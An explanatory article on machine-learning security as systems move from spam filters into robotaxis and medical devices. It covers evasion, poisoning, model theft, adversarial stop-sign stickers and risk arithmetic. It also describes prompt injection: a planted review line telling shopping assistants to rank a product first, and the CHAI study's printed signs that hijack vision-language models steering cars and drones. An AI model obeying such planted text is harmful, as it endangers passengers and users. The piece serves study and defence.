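# How the attack surface and the cost of failure grow as machine learning moves from spam filters and recommenders into transport and healthcare

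## Where machine learning started and where it is used now

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of writing their rules by hand. To build a modern spam filter, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted into junk and ordinary mail. A procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the sorting as closely as possible. The finished program, called a model, then sends each new message to the inbox or the junk folder.

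Machine learning first spread widely in uses where a wrong answer did little harm, such as mail sorting, film suggestions and advertising. It now also steers driverless taxis and marks suspected disease on scans. These newer uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill people. All machine learning systems, including the low-stakes ones, have an attack surface, which is all the points where someone can feed data to the system, change it, read from it or stop it. A learned model has a larger attack surface than ordinary software because anyone who can influence its training examples can influence the model itself.

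### One prediction, from data to action

During training, a very simple spam filter counts how often each word occurs in junk and in ordinary mail. It gives the word a weight, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in junk to its frequency in ordinary mail. "Pills", twenty times as common in junk, gets a weight of about +3. "Discount" gets +2. "Meeting", nearly three times as common in ordinary mail, gets −1. The filter then adds up the weights of the words in each new message and compares the total with a threshold, say 2. A message reading "discount pills" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder. Real filters of the early 2000s were more elaborate, but many worked on this principle, known as naive Bayes.

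An attacker can enter at five places along this path, and the same five exist in a vehicle or a hospital.

| Point of entry | Spam filter | Driverless taxi | Software that reads scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Messages that users have sorted | Recorded drives with labelled objects | Past scans with doctors' findings |
| Input | The new message | Camera, laser, radar and positioning signals | The patient's scan |
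| Model | The word weights | Driving software on board | An image classifier |
| Output | Junk folder or inbox | Commands to steering, throttle and brakes | A mark on the image, or a place in the reading queue |
| Supporting computers | Mail servers | Update servers, map servers, links to remote staff | The hospital's image store and network |

The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on whether a person checks it before it takes effect. A radiologist can look at a marked scan and disagree with the mark, but no one approves a driverless taxi's braking commands before the taxi carries them out. Engineers call the taxi's arrangement a closed loop.

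### Four kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The sender of "discount pills" adds four office words, each with a weight of −1, to the end of the message. The score drops from 5 to 1, so the message reaches the inbox, and the advertisement is as legible as before. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Changes to a picture can be too slight for a person to notice, so a seller might retouch the photograph of a banned product until it passes a marketplace's automatic check.

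Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants data in the training set so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, a sender might mail out junk full of office vocabulary. Recipients mark it as junk, the next round of training gives "meeting" more weight as a sign of spam, and the filter starts to block real invitations. In an online shop, an attacker might invent customers who all give one product five stars.

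In model theft, an attacker obtains a copy of a model or works out its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The attacker can break into the computer that holds the model, but repeatedly querying the model can be enough. For example, spammers who own a mailbox behind a spam filter can send themselves test messages and infer the filter's weights from which ones arrive. A rival shop could study a pricing model in much the same way. The copy is valuable in itself, and it also lets the thief practice evading the model without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

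Prompt injection is the newest of these and affects language models, which learn from large bodies of text and respond in text. The attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add a line to a product review instructing any shopping assistant to rank the product first. This can work because the model receives the customer's request and the review as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and other content. Chatbots that give medical advice have the same weakness.

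### Filters and recommenders under attack

Spammers adapted to learned filters as soon as the filters came into wide use. Standard training assumes that future messages will follow the same distribution as past ones, whatever the filter does. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) dropped that assumption and treated filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. Every change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message through. The designer works out this best reply in advance and adjusts the decision rule to allow for it. On collections of real spam, the resulting filter did far better than one trained in the standard way, but the game gave each side full knowledge of the other, which real opponents lack.

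Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how well adding harmless words to spam gets it past two common kinds of filter. Without any feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the currently blocked spam past either kind by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could learn from test messages needed only 30 words, which shows how much being able to query a model helps. The half that got through is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended wrong output. The experiment did not measure how many recipients then bought what the spam advertised.

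Recommenders, the programs that suggest films or products, were also open to manipulation. Many of them predict what a customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar tastes, so anyone who can open accounts can influence the predictions with false ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, added invented users to a database of real film ratings. Each invented user rated many films close to the average, to resemble many real users, and then gave the target film the highest or lowest mark. Methods that compare users were much easier to manipulate than methods that compare items. Pranksters had already manipulated a commercial recommender by 2002, when Amazon had to remove a link that offered a sex manual to readers of a devotional book by the television preacher Pat Robertson.

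Operators could tolerate these errors. A spam message in the inbox wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, and a bad film suggestion wastes less. The errors were also easy to see, since users complained or clicked the junk button, and every click provided a new training example. Once enough people had marked the padded messages as junk, the padding no longer got them past the filter.

Retraining was never a complete answer, because it exposes the filter to poisoning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made a widely used filter useless by teaching it to block legitimate mail, while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Even then, an operator could discard the poisoned messages, restore an earlier version of the filter and apologise to users.

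### Data products, decision sciences and cyber-physical systems

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) treat such errors as a safety matter only if they cause harm, which they define as an unwanted outcome whose severity for people passes a threshold. They sort the uses of machine learning into three settings, which differ in how people take part, how much data there is, how quickly consequences follow and how severe they are.

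Data products automate information tasks such as spam filtering, placing web advertisements and recommending media. Their developers can train on billions of examples, run large trials that give different users different versions, and judge the results by averages over millions of clicks. Varshney and Alemzadeh concede that some emails matter more than others, and that someone who is shown advertisements for worse-paid jobs may end up with a worse life. They decline to call this a safety issue because they consider the consequence delayed and only hypothetical. This is the most debatable step in their scheme, since a filter that hides a letter about a biopsy result can do serious harm, even if the harm comes a month later. The scheme is right about the typical case, because most blocked messages are not biopsy results, and a patient can get the result in other ways.

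In the decision sciences, a model helps people make important decisions about other people, such as whether to grant parole or a loan, or which treatment to give. A person still decides whether to act on the model's output. One of the paper's cases is approving solar panel loans for poor households in rural India. The possible outcomes are few, often just yes or no, and it is usually clear which one is bad. Harm can follow almost immediately. Data are scarcer than in web products, and a model may make too few predictions for its mistakes to average out, as they can over many clicks.

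Cyber-physical systems combine computing with machinery. The paper's examples are surgical robots, in which learned models were beginning to take over parts of tasks such as suturing and knot-tying, and self-driving cars. A self-driving car combines laser, radar, video and satellite-positioning data into a three-dimensional map, estimates its own place on it, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. It can meet too many situations for anyone to list them all, estimate the harm possible in each, or collect training examples of every one. A loan office can guard against errors by passing doubtful cases to a human examiner, but this does not work for decisions due within milliseconds.

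The scheme grew out of a simpler one in Varshney's (2016) *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, which separated consequential uses, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, from low-stakes uses at large scale, such as choosing the top story on a news site or the compression of streamed video. Varshney observed that uses where errors do more harm also tend to have more uncertainty about whether the training examples resemble future cases. The two need not go together, but if they do, machine learning has moved towards settings where errors do more harm and past performance is a poorer guide.

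The three settings describe how people use a model, not what is inside it. Similar image classifiers can sort holiday photographs, flag a shadow on a lung or pick out a pedestrian. Healthcare spans more than one setting, since software that flags a scan for a radiologist supports a decision, while a surgical robot moves instruments inside a patient. A product can also change setting while its model stays the same. Decision support becomes a closed loop if a clinic stops checking the software's suggestions and lets them take effect directly.

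### The scale in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The company's public figure has hardly changed since March. On 17 November, a spokesperson still put it at "over half a million trips each week", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm.

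Filings with California's regulator give a firmer number for that state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, about 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, nearly half of them with no passenger aboard. These empty miles also expose other road users to the software.

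Recall notices are a good guide to fleet size because a fault in shared software usually affects every car that runs it. In June the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), acknowledged a recall of 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two further recalls in November, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Tesla is growing faster from a smaller base. The number of its autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), although a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

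The usual measure of machine learning's use in medicine is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of products it has authorised for sale, published on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Independent trackers had counted 1,451 at the end of 2025, of which 1,104 (76%) were in radiology. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it depends on whether the public summary of an authorisation uses AI-related terms. None of the authorised devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), so the list does not include the chatbots that doctors and patients consult.

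Authorisation is also weak evidence of how many hospitals use a device, or of whether patients do better for it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on each device cleared up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

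## How the cost of an error changes

An operator can estimate what a system's mistakes will cost by multiplying four numbers:

expected loss = decisions × error rate × chance that an error causes harm × cost of the harm

The table applies this to a spam filter and to a model that recommends drug doses in a hospital. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Spam filter | Dosing model |
|---|---|---|
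| Decisions a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors a day | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that an error causes harm | 100% | 2% |
| Cost of the harm | $0.01 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected loss a day | $10 | $200,000 |

Both systems are right 99.9% of the time, but the dosing model's errors cost 20,000 times as much in total as the filter's, even though it makes a thousandth as many decisions. If a death or lifelong injury were valued at $1 million instead of $10 million, the dosing model's errors would still cost 2,000 times as much.

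To cut the dosing model's loss to $10 a day through accuracy alone, its developers would have to reduce its errors from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 20 million, or about one error every 55 years at 1,000 decisions a day. It may be easier to catch more of the errors before they reach a patient. A pharmacist who catches half of the dangerous doses halves the loss, just as halving the error rate would.

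A daily average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. The filter makes about 1,000 errors every day, so its daily cost stays close to $10. The dosing model costs nothing on most days and $10 million on about one day in 50. A hospital that tried the model for a month would have a better than even chance of seeing no severe harm.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a million wasted cents the same weight as one $10,000 injury, even though they differ in whether anyone can undo them. A user can retrieve a real message from the junk folder, whereas a doctor can sometimes treat an overdose but cannot undo the dose.

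The time available to catch an error also differs. A message wrongly marked as spam can usually wait until its reader next checks the junk folder, and an hour may pass before a nurse gives a wrongly prescribed drug. In a moving car, a wrong steering command takes effect before anyone can review it.

Some systems have a safe default, an action that does little harm when the system is unsure. A spam filter can deliver a doubtful message. An automated vehicle that cannot continue tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, but a stopped car is a hazard on a fast road or a level crossing. Medicine often has no safe default. For example, either too much or too little insulin can kill a patient with diabetes.

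Giving 50 patients a wrong dose on one morning can do more harm than giving it to them on 50 separate days, even though the expected loss is the same. A hospital can usually cope with one such patient at a time, but 50 at once could fill its intensive care beds, and some might die who would otherwise have lived. Simultaneous errors are a realistic danger in hospitals and in fleets of cars that share software, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake on the same input.

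Finally, higher stakes give an attacker more to gain. A spammer earns very little from each message and has to get huge numbers through, which gives the filter's operator plenty of examples to learn from. An extortionist who can halt a hospital or a taxi fleet may need to succeed only once. Someone who wants to hurt a company might gain from an attack without collecting a ransom. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, raised the concern that public anger over a crash by an immature driverless car could stop the whole industry.

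### Spoiled food and threatened plasma

In autumn 2026, intruders raised the temperature settings of refrigeration systems across Europe. The controllers were conventional devices that follow settings entered by an operator, not machine learning systems. The attacks are still a useful comparison because similar intrusions reached both supermarkets and blood banks.

Hackers attacked the refrigeration of 700 French supermarkets in October, and by early November the attacks had reached grocers in 12 countries, according to The Korea Times' *French blood banks face cyberattack, no blood damaged* (2026). Some systems were set to 122°F (50°C). AP's *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised* reported that the shops lost tons of food, at a total cost of millions.

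On the night of 1 November, intruders hit a company that supplies refrigeration to the French national blood service, EFS. They raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds to extreme levels at three EFS cold stores, which held plasma, the liquid part of blood, for transfusions and for making medicines. Rooms that should have stayed at −30°C could have warmed to 110°C, according to the French weekly Le Canard enchaîné, as relayed by the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Od –30 do 110 stopinj*. EFS is the only civilian blood service in France and supplies about 1,900 healthcare facilities (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack hits French blood banks*, 2026), so hospitals could not have turned to a domestic competitor.

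EFS lost no plasma. Alarms sounded, a duty technician noticed the abnormal rise in temperature, and staff moved or secured the bags. EFS then disabled remote access to the equipment. Staff had time to act because a cold room warms slowly. The alarms also kept working after the intruders changed the controllers' settings, but they would not have sounded if they had taken their limits from those settings.

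The intruders may not have needed much skill. Xavier Bellekens, chief executive of the security company Lupovis, told Help Net Security that between 20 and 30 October the company observed attempts to log in to one make of refrigeration controller, mostly with factory-default passwords that anyone can look up. These attempts do not show how the intruders reached the blood service's supplier. No group had claimed responsibility by 5 November, and police had found no motive.

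### Average accuracy and chosen inputs

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as an average over a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. The 0.1% error rate in the table is such an average. It is a good forecast only if future inputs resemble the test set. But an attacker looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, however rare they are in ordinary use.

Suppose an attacker can alter 10 of the dosing model's 1,000 daily inputs, and the model errs on half of them. That rate is plausible, since Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past their filters. The model now makes about six errors a day, five on the altered inputs and one on the other 990. Its accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%, but its expected loss rises sixfold, to about $1.2 million a day.

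That calculation assumes that only 2% of errors are severe, but an attacker who understands the drug can also choose which errors to cause. If half of the five induced errors are severe, the expected loss is about $25 million a day, more than 100 times the loss without the attack, and the accuracy is still 99.4%.

Even if an attacker made the filter misclassify all of its million daily messages, the errors would cost $10,000 a day at a cent each, a twentieth of what the dosing model's errors cost on a day with no attacker. The cent is an average, and a single fraudulent message can cost its reader far more.

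A bigger test set gives a more precise error rate for ordinary inputs but leaves an attacker's inputs untested. Developers need to measure separately how often the model fails when someone who knows how it works is trying to make it fail. They also need to work out how many of those failures would hurt someone, which the attack success rate does not measure.

### 275 million miles without a death

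When a harm is rare, even its average rate takes a long time to establish. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, which for human drivers is 1.09 in 100 million. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a very small F, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn), where e is about 2.718.

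A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers could have a lucky run. To be 95% confident that a clean record is not just luck, the tester needs a distance that such a fleet would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05

Fn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 ÷ F = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three, which divides three by the failure rate, works for any rare event. Human drivers are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches them on that measure.

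A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

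Fleets have grown since then, and at the pace Waymo's cars kept in California in the third quarter of 2026, 275 million miles would take about two years. But companies running commercial fleets collect this evidence while the public is already in and around their cars. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The human benchmark is imperfect too, because it covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human death rate and so raise the mileage needed to show that the cars match it.

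None of this mileage is evidence that a car can withstand a deliberate attack. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same small, independent chance of failure, but the chance of an attack depends on what potential attackers know and want. If no one attacks a fleet during its 275 million miles, its resistance to attack has not been tested. Once someone finds an attack that works, they can repeat it as often as they like on the same software that had the clean record.

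### The FDA's two axes

The FDA has begun to consider how to grade medical software by the harm its errors could cause. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices built on models that generate text, images or other content. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

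The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. The FDA distinguishes four levels: information that does not push the user towards any action, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples:

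| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Software that acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the axes mirror ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which uses the probability and severity of harm. The axes also correspond to the last two factors of the expected-loss formula. The more independently software acts, the fewer people can stop an error before it reaches a patient. The grid leaves out the number of decisions, though, and a chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice to ten million people could do more total harm than a stroke tool in one hospital.

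Neither axis accounts for attacks, but one of the ten elements the FDA suggests for testing covers prompt injection and other attempts to push a device outside its intended use. The agency also concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive.

Placing a product on the grid takes judgement. In the FDA's view, an instruction is still an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a conversation can start with general information and become more directive. A tool can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough, so one that sends everyone to the emergency department does not count as safe.

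Industry's main complaint is that the grid is too vague to use. In comments dated 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supported the two axes but found no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It also fears sharp lines between categories. If a small change in how a company describes its product greatly changes the evidence required, the Chamber expects companies to design around the line instead of the risk. Nor does it want the grid to become an unofficial system for classifying devices. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

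The Chamber's objection on patients is weaker. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that what matters is how the output leads to action, including who reviews it and how qualified they are. This test is sensible, and a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment would pass it. But when software tells a patient at home to change a dose tonight, the patient is the only reviewer, so that product ranks high on the grid by the Chamber's own test.

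The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and not all came from industry. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies held responsible for the safety and effectiveness of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. There is also an economic argument for holding developers responsible, since a developer that pays nothing for its product's errors has less reason to prevent them.

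The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, welcomes the idea, arguing that a study before launch examines one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted. Spam filters have always improved this way. The approach suits devices whose errors are easy to notice and correct, but at the severe end of the grid, monitoring may detect an error only after it has injured someone.

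One test the FDA suggests, shadow deployment, avoids part of this problem. The device runs on real cases as they come in, and staff record its outputs but don't use them in the patients' care. The test covers only the cases that happen to arrive, so, like a taxi's mileage, it cannot show how well the device would withstand an attack.

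## Deceiving a vehicle through its sensors

A driverless car has to take in whatever is on the street, so anyone on the street can feed it data. An attacker can use a printer to alter a road sign, a laser to interfere with the car's lidar (which measures distances with pulses of light), or a radio transmitter to give the car a false position. None of these attacks requires a password or contact with the car's computers.

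A wrong sensor reading has to pass through several more steps before it changes how the car moves. Much of the disagreement about these attacks comes from experiments that tested only one of those steps.

### From the sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and its camera takes 20 frames a second. In each frame, a learned model called a detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and labels them. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so the system does not lose the sign if the detector misses it in one frame. Planning software calculates where the car has to stop, and control software applies the brakes.

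The car covers about 13 metres a second and needs about 15 metres to stop. If the detector can detect the sign from 30 metres away, it has 1.1 seconds, or about 22 frames, to do so before the car must brake.

| Step | What the software does | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records the scene | The lens, with a sticker |
| Detection | Finds and labels the sign | The sign's surface, or a fake sign nearby |
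| Tracking | Links detections across frames | How many frames in a row go wrong |
| Planning | Decides where to stop | Where on the approach the errors fall |
| Braking | Slows the car | Nothing directly |

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes the lens sticker, whose pattern of dots causes errors without changing the objects in view, but the attacker has to reach the car to apply it. Most research has focused on signs, which are left unguarded.

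### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The best-known altered signs come from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Earlier researchers had mostly altered digital images or printed them on paper. This team wanted stickers for a real stop sign that would work from many distances and angles. They collected photographs of signs under varied conditions, added artificial changes in brightness and position, and had a computer search for the one pattern that made this total as small as possible:

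size of the change + printing error + average distance from the attacker's chosen answer

The average covers all the views, so a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly. The team also limited the changes to small areas of the sign so that the black and white stickers would pass for graffiti. Their model classified the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

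The model was a classifier, which labels an image already cropped to the sign. The researchers had built it themselves, had full access to its workings while they designed the stickers, and did not use its output to steer a car.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois argued that such attacks posed little danger to cars. They pointed out that a pattern which fools a model from one distance often fails from another, because the camera sees its fine details differently. They altered pictures of stop signs by three existing methods, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one method, the detector found the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

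They also fixed larger altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case the detector misclassified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others. They suggested that a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct errors like that.

Their figures were less reassuring than their title. At the longer distance the detector found just 28% of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One of the attacks on a classifier also grew stronger with distance, cutting recognition to 70% of the normal rate at half a metre and to 23% at one and a half metres. Eykholt's method searched for a pattern that would survive a change of view, but none of these three methods did.

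In October, the Illinois group ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on videos of the stickered signs from that work. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both found the signs about as well as ordinary stop signs. Their explanation was that a classifier gets a crop with the sign always in the same place, while a detector has to draw its own box, which is usually a little off, so the pattern lands in a different position each time.

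By December the same group had found patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, although the changes had to be large. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) called it surprising that such examples exist. Eykholt's team also extended its method to YOLO. So changes in distance and angle make an attack harder to design but do not rule it out.

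### What a misread frame does to the car

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking also makes attacks harder, but that carefully made patterns can still get past it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reported a more thorough test, which followed errors through to whether the vehicle stopped at the stop line.

Researchers printed full-size stop signs using three published attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the path of a car in its lane. They measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance, then fed those rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and braking software. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran a stop sign, even though the most effective attack had a 71% success rate against its detector.

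The stickers account for only about five percentage points of that 71%. The detector, an early version of YOLO, could not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond about 20 metres, and the average counts misses at those distances as successes for the attacker. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for an unaltered sign is about 66%.

Other attacks substantially reduced detection, but at distances too far from the sign to affect braking. One cut a newer detector's success rate from 80% to 38% at 20 to 25 metres. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, and the tracker kept tracking it from there.

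An attacker can plan for this. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for how large a sign looks at each distance and where the car must begin to brake, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The zero in their first experiment therefore reflects the limits of the attacks published up to then rather than a property of the car.

### Four cars on sale

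A simulator built from public software may still differ from the systems in the cars people drive. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024 from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They did not say which four, under their agreement with the manufacturers.

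The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed altered signs against two public detectors and hoped the same patterns would work on the cars. Three attack methods and two detectors gave six altered versions of each sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made 30 combinations of car and altered sign. The team tried each combination three times, at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

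Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two worked every time against the stop-sign display of the car that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. All six altered signs failed against that car's speed-limit display. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when transferring their attacks to an unfamiliar model.

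An attacker needs only one combination that works, though, and can buy or rent the car to practise on. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. The experiment also measured only what appeared on a display, so it does not show that any of the cars would have driven through a junction.

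While investigating why so many attacks failed, the team found that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers held a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically retains an object for three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign with its location on the road and discarded it only after passing that location.

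With a memory like this, a car only has to recognise the sign once on the approach for the stickers to fail. But the memory cannot fully explain why cars resisted the attacks. The car without it resisted all six altered stop signs, and the one car that the attacks fooled had it.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Suppose stickers work so well that a detector recognises a stop sign in only 10% of frames, and the car gets 20 frames. If one recognised frame is enough for the car to store the sign, the attack succeeds only when the detector misses the sign in all 20:

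0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An attack that works on 90% of frames thus works on about 12% of approaches. A fake sign benefits from the same rule. If it registers in 10% of frames, the chance that the car accepts it at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A car that decided by majority vote, as Lu and colleagues proposed, would have the opposite weakness.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Chance of missing a real sign recognised in 10% of frames | Chance of accepting a fake sign that registers in 10% of frames |
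|---|---|---|
| One frame out of 20 is enough | 12% | 88% |
| At least 11 frames out of 20 | Over 99.999% | Less than one in a million |

A designer therefore has to choose which error to risk. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, and detecting one that isn't there can make the car brake hard in front of other traffic.

These figures assume that the frames are independent, but real frames are not. Two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart show the sign from nearly the same place, so stickers that work in one will probably work in the next. If the 20 frames behaved like five independent groups, the vehicle would miss the hidden sign 59% of the time and accept the fake one 41% of the time. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, the figures would be 90% and 10%.

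The car-park test suggests that the dependence between frames can be strong. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, or about 270 frames at 20 a second. Even if the stickers worked on 99% of frames, they would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 7% of the time if the frames were independent. Yet both successful signs worked in three runs out of three. Either that car needed to read a sign correctly in more than one frame to store it, or the patterns fooled it from almost everywhere on the approach, which Lu and colleagues had doubted was possible.

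Wang and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for published attacks, but over short stretches of road instead of single frames. Stickers from Eykholt's team succeeded against 57% of frames on average when the attacker had full access to the detector, but against 6.6% of approaches once the calculation included memory. For another method, which had both a hiding and a faking version, Wang's team estimated success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for faking against unfamiliar models. Their road test covered only hiding, although faking should be easier according to their own formula.

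### Signs that a model takes as instructions

Stickers exploit a model's mistakes about shapes and colours. Some experimental vehicles now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Their developers hope that the models' broad knowledge will help a car or drone cope with situations missing from its training data. Because these models can read, an attacker can also carry out prompt injection with a printed sign.

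*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested this on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, in three tasks. In the driving task, which used a system called DriveLM, the model had to answer a series of questions about photographs from six cameras on a real car, and then decide what the car should do. In the tracking task, a drone had to pick out a police car that matched a description. In the landing task, a drone in trouble had to choose the safer of two rooftops.

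A second language model proposed short phrases, tested them on the target model and used the results to propose better ones. A search program then varied the colours of the sign and its lettering. The researchers looked for signs that worked across a set of images, since an attacker cannot know exactly which picture the camera will take. The wording mattered most, but colour could also have a large effect. In the landing task, choosing colours carefully raised GPT-4o's error rate from about 26% to 73%.

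The paper reports top success rates of 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking, although its detailed tracking results are closer to 92%. For landing, the university's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), reports 68.1%, while the revised paper reports 72.8%. The results on new images, which were not used to design the signs, are more informative because they include how often each model gave the attacker's answer with no sign present.

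| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

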